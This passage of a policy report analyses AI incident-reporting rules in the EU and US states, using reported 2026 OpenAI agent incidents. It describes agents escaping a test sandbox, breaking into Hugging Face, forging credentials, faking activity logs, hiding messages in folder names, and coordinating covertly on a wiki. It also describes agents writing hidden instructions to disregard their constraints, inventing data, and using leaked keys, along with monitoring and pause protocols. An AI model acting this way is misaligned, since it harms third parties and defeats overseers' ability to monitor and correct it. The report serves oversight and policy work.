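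### The German wiki

The first publicly known filing by a developer of general-purpose models concerned an event that does not fit easily into any of these categories. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents took over DSEwiki, a dormant German-language wiki for programmers, and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. They left about 18,000 messages there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that thousands of agents were involved and that they had allegedly ignored instructions.

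Outside researchers revealed the episode. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had behaved in ways their developer did not intend. Two days later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said OpenAI had sent an incident report. He did not say when it arrived, and neither the company nor the Commission has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy.

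Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything publicly. The 15-day limit applies only to serious incidents. If it applied here and started when leadership found out, the report may have been late.

On the known facts, the episode probably was not a serious incident. Nobody died, and a dormant hobby site is not critical infrastructure. Nobody has shown serious harm to property or an infringement of fundamental rights. Even the cybersecurity category is doubtful, because the agents were writing on a site that lets anyone write. The episode looks more like a near miss, or a warning about what such agents might do elsewhere. The Code could require OpenAI to reassess its safety framework in response, but not to file a report.

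OpenAI responded that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised to publish its own framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objected that the company had signed such a standard, the EU Code, but conceded that the wiki fits none of the Code's categories cleanly. OpenAI is right about the gap. A regulator would want to know that thousands of agents had coordinated for two months on a site their developer was not watching, whether or not anyone was harmed.

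The filing is weak evidence of where the reporting threshold lies, because OpenAI may have thought the report compulsory or may have filed as a precaution once the story was public. The report's contents might help to settle this, but such reports go only to the authorities. Regnier indicated what the Commission looks for in them, saying that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they intend to take.

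OpenAI did not file a report in every case. A Commission spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that the AI Office knew of a security incident called "RubyGems" and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had sent no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company must report it.

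### Requests for information

The AI Office can also request information without waiting for a report. In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, disclosed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews reporting that linked the requests to the Hugging Face breach and to a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

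Such a request avoids some of the difficulty over thresholds, because the AI Office can choose its questions and does not have to accept the company's view of what was serious. But it works only for events the AI Office has already heard about, so it cannot replace a duty to report. It also depends on whether the Act applies, which lawyers dispute, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

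### Models that have never been released

The dispute is largely about models that a company tests or uses internally and has never sold. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model. It has not said whether the agents on the wiki were also internal research models.

The text of the Act gives developers a good argument that it does not cover models before release. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service (Osborne Clarke, 2026). The definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. The legislature amended other parts of Article 2 in the Omnibus but did not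 change this exclusion.

Signatories of the Code, however, commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which Samwald and colleagues take to include development before release. Their definition of a model also includes its different versions, among them the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. An unreleased version of a model already on sale might therefore be covered. But the Code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act and cannot extend it to a model that the legislature excluded.

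There is a stronger argument that the Act covers models a company uses in its own business while still deciding whether to sell them. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can count as being on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. An agent that writes production code for its developer every day may therefore fall within the Act even though no customer can buy it. The argument is weaker for a model that is only being tested, and it may also fail if the company uses the model entirely outside the EU.

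Article 55 probably does not apply to a research model that has only been tested, but it may well apply to one in regular internal use in Europe. The European Commission's view will guide its enforcement, but its *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. The American state laws avoid this uncertainty by applying from the start of training.

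## Finding and classifying incidents inside a company

Every reporting deadline in the American and European rules starts when the developer learns something, such as that an incident has occurred or that its model was involved. A company that notices an incident late or misjudges it may file late or never file. OpenAI has described its internal procedure in several public documents, and California is now suing the company over how it tested and monitored its models in practice.

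The main document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, summarizes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI (2026) published the framework on May 28 to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. The plan defines incidents more broadly than the law does, in terms meant for people who have to respond to them. The company then checks which of these are legally reportable. This order is sensible because nobody should have to work out whether the law applies before stopping an agent. But OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and an agent that breaks into a server could fall under both plans.

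### Detection

Under the framework, OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, its staff, users' complaints, a regulator, the press, or its own reviews of activity on and off its platform. Users can complain about a chatbot's reply, but people outside the company cannot see an agent misbehave in a closed training run unless the agent gets out.

OpenAI has described using other AI models to review its chatbot's past conversations with the public, where users' settings allow it. These models look for signs that a person's mood worsened, and then for anything the chatbot did to cause it. Because they review only past conversations, they can find patterns but will not detect an emergency while it is happening.

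Research models need a different kind of monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second system can check this reasoning and the models' actions for signs of deception or attempts to get around security. OpenAI had used this monitoring mainly on internal coding work, rather than research runs, before its agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI hosting company, in July 2026. OpenAI's technical report on the breach describes extending the monitoring, with the aim of covering every run in which a model can use tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

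The pause rule is probably the most valuable of these changes, because runs now stop when a doubt is unresolved. OpenAI believes the present system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate afterward, when it knew what to look for. The method also depends on models writing down what they are really doing. OpenAI's framework lists the ability to evade this kind of monitoring as one sign of the second of its three tiers of loss-of-control risk.

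### Triage and evidence

Triage means deciding whether an event is an incident, how serious it is and who needs to know. Suppose a monitor shows that an agent in a test run has logged in to another company's server with a password it found online. The on-call engineer first has to decide whether to stop the run. Then someone has to save the logs, the agent's messages and the exact version of the model before colleagues rebuild the machines. The team should also record who learned what and when, because a regulator may later ask when the reporting period began.

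A company can contain an incident without destroying the evidence. When OpenAI found on July 5 that agents had taken over an internal software repository, it took the repository offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials the same day.

The incident section of OpenAI's framework sets no severity levels or internal time limits. In the technical report, the company promised to add a misalignment protocol to its response plan. The protocol would specify which behaviors staff must escalate, such as attempts to get past a boundary or unauthorized coordination among agents, and who may pause activity, isolate systems or approve a restart. A company writing its own plan should decide these points before its first incident, because the engineer on call will have no time to negotiate them during one.

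### Deciding whether the law requires a report

As part of its response, OpenAI checks whether any law requires a report and whether other outside contact is advisable, for example under a voluntary commitment. If a report is due, staff draw on what they learned during the investigation and repair. The framework does not specify how early this check begins. The timing matters because an investigation can take weeks, and New York and Illinois will allow only 72 hours. A lawyer should therefore join at triage and be ready to file an incomplete report.

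Whether a company must report an incident may depend on the jurisdiction. In the password example, nobody has been hurt, so the three American states would require a report only if the event met every part of the deception test, which is unlikely. In the EU, if the AI Act covers the model, the intrusion might fall into the Code's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches. Data breach laws could also apply if the server held personal information. A company that decides not to file should record its reasons and revisit them when new facts emerge.

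### When staff disagree

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff take a safety concern to the Compliance team or raise it anonymously through the Integrity Line service. Compliance may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal group of safety leaders or the board's safety committee. The review checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI does not treat it as a formal investigation, so it may not help an employee who thinks well-informed leaders made the wrong decision.

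Suspected legal violations get stronger treatment because the policy counts violations of AI safety law as misconduct, which an investigator examines. OpenAI aims to acknowledge such a complaint within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. An employee who believes the company is withholding a compulsory report would therefore do better to describe it as a possible legal violation. Even then, an update after 30 days would come long after a 72-hour deadline. The policy always allows staff to go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI, and it lists the California Attorney General's hotline as one option.

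### Telling the people affected

Under the frontier AI laws, developers report incidents to authorities, but the victim also needs to be told so it can change passwords and check machines. Contacting the victim can also help the developer understand what happened. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face. The two companies compared their findings and realized they might be investigating the same incident.

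If an agent exploited a flaw in a supplier's software, the supplier needs to know too. OpenAI has an outbound disclosure policy for these cases, under which it prefers private channels to public bug trackers. When a security engineer finds the flaw, a second engineer reviews the disclosure, and a program manager keeps the records. The rules for notifying other affected parties are less settled. The planned misalignment protocol would make someone responsible for coordinating these notices "where appropriate", which leaves the company to judge when notice is appropriate.

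### Publishing what the law does not cover

Much of what goes wrong with models in testing falls below every legal threshold for reporting. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published the voluntary procedure it had promised for such cases in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Shortly before, outside researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki.

*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing and disclosing incidents. Any employee may flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI publishes cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, go to a slower "larger investigation" track. The company may issue an initial notice before it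 finishes investigating, but security, legal and disclosure obligations can delay the details. An employee who wants to disclose a case and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

The slowest track covers the cases with outside victims, so it will presumably contain many of the incidents that matter most to outsiders. None of the tracks can replace a legal filing, because six business days is at least twice as long as New York and Illinois will allow, and a post on a company website does not count as a report to the state.

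OpenAI disclosed six incidents along with the procedure. All of them involved unreleased models or training runs, as Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, notes:

- A model added unauthorized instructions to the summaries it wrote for its own later use, some telling it to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
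- A model looking for earnings figures searched public code for leaked access keys and used one. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services, without asking the user, in order to get citations or image-search results.
- Models in separate training samples used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange requests and answers.
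- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting services, although their instructions limited them to local files.

None of these incidents, as described, appears to meet the American definition of a critical safety incident. The hidden instructions come closest because they might count as deceiving the developer, but they do not demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The incidents are still worth knowing about. OpenAI's agents also used a message board in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and another developer that gives its agents a shared repository could check for the same behavior.

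### Other developers

According to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic, Google and Meta have each reported unexpected or uncontrolled behavior by AI systems. In one case, an Anthropic model got into three outside organizations.

OpenAI wrote its framework to meet California's publication rule, which applies to every large frontier developer. In Europe, Anthropic and Google have made the same commitments as OpenAI under the Code, but Meta has not signed it.

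Incident totals would be a poor measure of which company's models are safer, because a developer that monitors its research runs and counts near misses will report more incidents than one that does neither.

### How the process fails

A company may detect a problem and still not act on it. On June 27, about two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced it to agents that were using a software repository as a message board, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. An internal team had noticed the message board a month earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The people who understood the alert had no clear rule for escalating it, and OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were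 not aware of the message board or its significance.

Other incidents may have gone unnoticed for longer. OpenAI said its six reports described behavior it had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date two of the uploads to October and January. Either OpenAI took months to discover them or its description was imprecise.

Companies can also read a threshold so narrowly that very little crosses it. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required for a model with "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only if the model could also operate independently over long periods (Fortune, 2026). That dispute was about safeguards, not reporting, but companies could read the deception test in the American laws in a similarly narrow way. It would help if the person deciding whether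 to file a report did not work on the project that the report might delay.

Selective publication is harder for outsiders to detect. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not publicly disclosed the German wiki episode. According to Fortune (2026), the company considered the episode similar to misalignment it had already disclosed. Fortune also relays an allegation that executives pressed employees to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but that denial does not cover executives. The Next Web noted that the company had not explained when it learned of the episode or why it saw no need to disclose it.

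The September procedure is an improvement because it favors disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain. But OpenAI still chooses what to publish, and readers cannot tell whether the six reports are typical of what the company has found.

### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

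According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The state's press release put the number at "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) cautions that the figure does not necessarily mean 80 successful attacks on other companies' systems.

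News accounts differ on how many of these incidents were already public. Mills describes at least 80 that OpenAI never disclosed. Radar Digital reports that, according to the Attorney General's office, the company had disclosed 27 by the time of the lawsuit. The complaint's introduction gives only the total. Mills's count cannot be quite right, because it includes the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had announced in July. Radar Digital's figure is more plausible and would mean that about two-thirds of the incidents had stayed private, but it needs confirmation.

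OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In that reply, he did not dispute the number. The company also pointed to its stronger safeguards and published incident reports. On the day of the lawsuit, it announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing.

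The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is true, even an authority with legal power to demand the records could not get a full account of what OpenAI had found.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models and to pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. It is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, the state's incident-reporting law. SB 53's loss-of-control category requires a death or injury, so a developer could lose control of its agents 80 times without having to report any of the incidents to the state, as long as none met another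 part of the definition.

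## Worked example: was the 2026 Hugging Face breach reportable?

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Only one of the three state laws, California's SB 53, was in force at the time, and it probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, probably did, although the AI Act itself may not have.

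### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attempting high-risk cyber activity. The test environment was meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got around its controls, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and went looking for them there.

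Two models took part. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, played a smaller part. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using a software repository as a message board |
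| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the repository, and takes it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its cyber evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again, through a different weakness |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was behind it |
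| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to agents misbehaving inside its own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. OpenAI (2026) said in its July 21 statement that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. That is true of the July 19 alert, but that alert concerned OpenAI's network and came six days after the break-in had ended. According to a Reuters summary carried by WDEZ, OpenAI did not detect the activity until after the breach was contained and the FBI had been told.

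The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private data, including a large file from a user's account. John Lindsay of OpenAI later told California legislators that the company had found no evidence of "broad" access to Hugging Face customer data, which does not rule out access to some of it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

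Other companies' customers were affected too. On July 28, OpenAI said the agents had used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data. According to the technical report, an agent took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform was not compromised. Agents also stored credentials and attack files in an account at a service OpenAI does not name.

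More details emerged well after the first legal analyses. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* notes a technical reconstruction from September 25, in which outside researchers found that the agents had created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack. OpenAI said this was consistent with activity it was already investigating. An opinion from July or August on whether the breach was reportable may therefore rest on an outdated account of what happened.

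### The American definition, part by part

From January 2027, New York and Illinois will use California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the same breach would raise the same questions there.

The definition matters only if at least one of the models exceeded the training threshold of 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but this does not establish that either model crossed the threshold. The rest of this analysis assumes that at least one did.

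The parts of the definition that require harm are easy to rule out. Nobody is known to have died or been hurt, and nobody has suggested damage near $1 billion. This was plainly a loss of control in the ordinary sense, since the agents spent days attacking another company without their developer's knowledge, but the legal definition also requires a death or an injury.

That leaves the deception category. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, analyzed it in July and found every step debatable.

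**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The models got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. This looks like deception, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the models may simply have used every available means of solving the task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

The evidence on this point has become stronger. According to Mission Local, an independent report in late August found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI's technical report describes agents forging administrator credentials. It also describes them putting messages in folder names after the company shut down their first message board, although this may have been the only method that still worked. The faked logs matter most because developers rely on logs to see what their models are doing.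 If OpenAI used these logs for monitoring, this part of the test is probably met. A forged credential is weaker evidence because it gets past a computer system without necessarily deceiving the people who run it.

**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.** The breach began during an evaluation, but that alone does not exempt OpenAI from reporting it. SB 53's exclusion applies only when the evaluation was designed to elicit the deceptive behavior in question. Mission Local makes the exclusion sound broader by describing the law as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation". ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment, not whether a model would deceive the company running the test. Arnold and Llerena are being cautious in calling this requirement arguably met.

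The requirement of **materially increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena think the breach fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that the law is meant to address, because it caused limited financial harm and no physical injury. They add that greater hacking skill makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI, and a company could hardly report them all.

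There is also a reasonable case that the breach was reportable. The statutory test is what an incident demonstrates about risk, and an incident can reveal a large risk without causing much harm. The agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours, with no human directing them. In its July statement, OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and acknowledged that capabilities previously seen as theoretical had worked against real systems. If the agents had thought the answers were on a hospital's network, they might have tried to break into that instead.

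The statute does not define "materially increased" or specify a baseline for the risk. If the baseline is what people believed before July, the breach arguably showed a material increase. If it is the risk that an improved model would pose anyway, the argument is much weaker. A lawyer could in good faith have advised OpenAI not to file, and probably would have.

### What California decided

California's legislature had already scheduled a hearing on AI and cybersecurity for August 10, and the breach became one of its main subjects. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether the state had received any reports through its SB 53 portal. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" (CalMatters,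 *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Snow also told the committees that what the state knew had come from voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation.

He did not say which threshold he meant, and he did not pick one when Bauer-Kahan listed several, apparently including computing power and spending as well as injuries and damage. Nobody discussed the deception category, the only one that might have applied. The official background paper for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also leaves it out, describing the incidents companies must report as those resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

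Snow's testimony is therefore good evidence of how the state treated the breach, but we can infer little from it about what the deception category means. Cal OES may have privately considered the category and rejected it, or overlooked it. Snow also spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

OpenAI took no position. Lindsay said that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings, and that he could not give a categorical legal classification while the investigation continued. Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, said that one of the models in her company's recent incidents was not a frontier model, and wondered whether the training threshold should be lower.

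A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the state had not meant it to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That reasoning holds for some incidents, such as the theft of an OpenAI employee's password, which the state does not need to learn about through an AI safety law.

But in the Hugging Face breach, the AI company's own models carried out the attack, and nobody had told them to. Snow described this and similar incidents as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models breaking into the live systems of uninvolved businesses on their own. It is hard to see why a law meant to keep the state informed about frontier models should exclude such attacks. Snow said his office was reviewing the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's own leaders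 have since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

### The EU rules

The incident fits best under the Code of Practice's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which expressly includes cyberattacks. Administrator-level access to another company's production systems is clearly serious. A signatory would have five days to report the incident.

The AI Act's own definition is harder to satisfy, because a cybersecurity breach is not one of the outcomes that make an incident "serious". OpenAI's critics would have to show that the breach led to one of those outcomes. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the usual sense. The cost of the cleanup might amount to serious harm to property, but that cost is not known. The breach might also have led to an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, which include the protection of personal data. That depends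 on whether the private data the agents copied included personal data.

Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* sets out the argument that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and that the reporting duty relates to market access. This is persuasive for the research model, because OpenAI never intended to release it and only a small number of staff used it, for research. The model was not doing the company's everyday work, so the argument that the Act covers models in regular internal use carries little weight here.

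Unlike the research model, GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards for the evaluation, but the Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. According to OpenAI, one GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server, another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten protected rows from a dataset used to evaluate models. So even if the research model is excluded, a model on the market had broken into another company's systems.

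OpenAI could reply that GPT-5.6 Sol's part was too small to be serious on its own. But the agents shared credentials and tools, so separating one model's contribution from the rest would be artificial. The Act also covers incidents that a system leads to indirectly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. If the agents had all run on the research model, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting the breach.

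The Commission could not yet fine anyone when the breach occurred, but the duty to report was already almost a year old.

### The deadlines on a calendar

The reporting periods depend on when OpenAI knew enough to trigger them. The best-supported date is July 20, when it found evidence linking its agents to the breach. A strict regulator might choose July 19, when the alert came in, but OpenAI says it had no sign of a connection to Hugging Face that day. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on July 17, which supports this account.

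| Rule | Due if the period began July 19 | Due if it began July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours (from 2027) | July 22 | July 23 |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach, 5 days | July 24 | July 25 |
| California, 15 days | August 3 | August 4 |
| EU Code, serious harm to property or a fundamental-rights infringement, 15 days | August 3 | August 4 |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21, before any of these dates. It seems to have told the European Commission by July 21 too. In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo quotes a Commission official who said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before their incidents became public.

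However, OpenAI's early contact with the Commission may not have counted as the initial report. The Code lists seven items for that report, including the chain of events and the evidence of the model's involvement. OpenAI can hardly have had all of them within a day, though it could have filed anyway and said what was missing. The official also said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", which suggests that the first contact was informal. If that contact did count as the initial report, an update was due by August 18. By then OpenAI had published two short updates and spoken at a security conference, but the Code requires updates to go to the AI Office.

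A deadline that runs from discovery also does not speed up discovery. The agents broke in on July 11, and OpenAI worked out nine days later that they were its own. Hugging Face's report to law enforcement could not make up for this delay because, as HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains, Hugging Face could not yet identify the model behind the attack.

OpenAI discovered the takeover of its own repository on July 5. If a law had required the company to report it, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 8, the day the agents got back onto the internet, and a five-day deadline on July 10, the day before they broke into Hugging Face. An agency could not have been sure of preventing the attack with so little notice. But to file the report, someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had done and get it approved, so the leaders responsible for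 incident response might have learned about the message board before the evaluations restarted.

### Which answers are settled

On the known facts, the harm-based parts of the American definition do not apply, and OpenAI went public before any of the deadlines would have expired. The other answers depend on facts that OpenAI or the authorities have not made public:

- **Training compute.** If neither model passed 10^26 operations, SB 53's reporting duty did not apply, whatever the agents did.
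- **The faked logs.** The deception argument is much stronger if the agents altered records that OpenAI used to monitor them, and did so to avoid being stopped.
- **The copied data.** Personal information belonging to people in the EU could bring the breach within the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident.
- **The release of GPT-5.6 Sol.** The argument for an EU duty assumes that OpenAI was already selling the model in Europe when the agents broke in.
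- **The message to Brussels.** Only OpenAI and the Commission know what the company sent, and whether either of them regarded it as a report under Article 55.

The AI Office may already have some of these answers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the office had sent OpenAI formal questions. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, according to Axios.

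Even if the breach had clearly been reportable in California, the state would have learned little from the filing, because its form requires so little information. OpenAI voluntarily published a technical report explaining how it detected the breach, what warnings came earlier and how quickly it told Hugging Face. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts would probably be more useful to the state than anything it received under SB 53.

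## Deciding whether reporting should be compulsory

A legislator who wants to know about AI incidents must first decide whether companies' reporting should be compulsory or voluntary. Wei and Heim reviewed 30 academic and policy articles on AI incident reporting and found that 18 did not discuss whether the system would be compulsory. Older industries have faced the same choice for decades, and several now have both a duty to report serious harm and a voluntary channel for everything else. The evidence on how well either one works is patchy, but it helps with the choice.

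### Seven choices in one system

Whether to make reporting compulsory is one of seven choices Wei and Heim identify in designing a reporting system. The table lists their options alongside what California chose in SB 53.

| Choice | Options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding companies accountable | Mostly accountability, since the reports contain too little detail for much learning |
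| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders, governments | Developers and the public, to Cal OES |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mainly safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly harm, plus some deception by models |
| Enforcement | Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for the public |
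| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential for developers |
| What follows a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing within government and an anonymized annual summary |

A "situation" is the stage of risk between a hazard and a near miss. For example, a coding agent that obeys hidden instructions is a hazard, and connecting it to a live customer database creates a situation.

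Whether reporting should be compulsory and who should receive the reports are linked decisions. Pilots are unlikely to report a mistake to an agency that may fine them for it, so a voluntary system works better when the recipient has no power to punish. Compulsory reports usually go to a regulator, which can act against a company that doesn't report. But regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make their oversight look poor, according to Wei and Heim.

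### What nine industries do

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. In these industries, compulsory reporting generally covers severe harm. For example, airlines must report certain accidents and collisions, and hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies.

Compulsion can produce reports. The US Food and Drug Administration runs a central database, MedWatch, for problems with drugs and medical devices. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers with a legal duty to report supply 90% of its contents. The estimate does not measure what share of all device failures reaches the database.

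People mostly report near misses through voluntary systems. Near misses are far more common than harmful events. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. A law that covers only severe harm will therefore miss most of the events engineers could learn from. Wei and Heim conclude that compulsory reporting alone may not be enough for learning.

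Their study describes how governments have built these systems more than it tests which ones work. It covers only American systems and does not weigh the costs of reporting against the benefits. We have to look at particular industries for evidence of results, and the best-documented ones differ from AI in important ways.

### Aviation: voluntary and confidential

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. The accident led to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976, as the ASRS newsletter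 recounts in *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

A pilot, controller or mechanic who has seen something go wrong can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to the *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details. The staff then remove everything that could identify the reporter and destroy the original. If the report describes a continuing hazard, ASRS cannot order a fix, but it sends an alert to whoever can make one. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might miss in bad weather.

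The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will not fine people or suspend their licenses over a violation if they report it to NASA within 10 days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime or an accident, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation in the previous five years.

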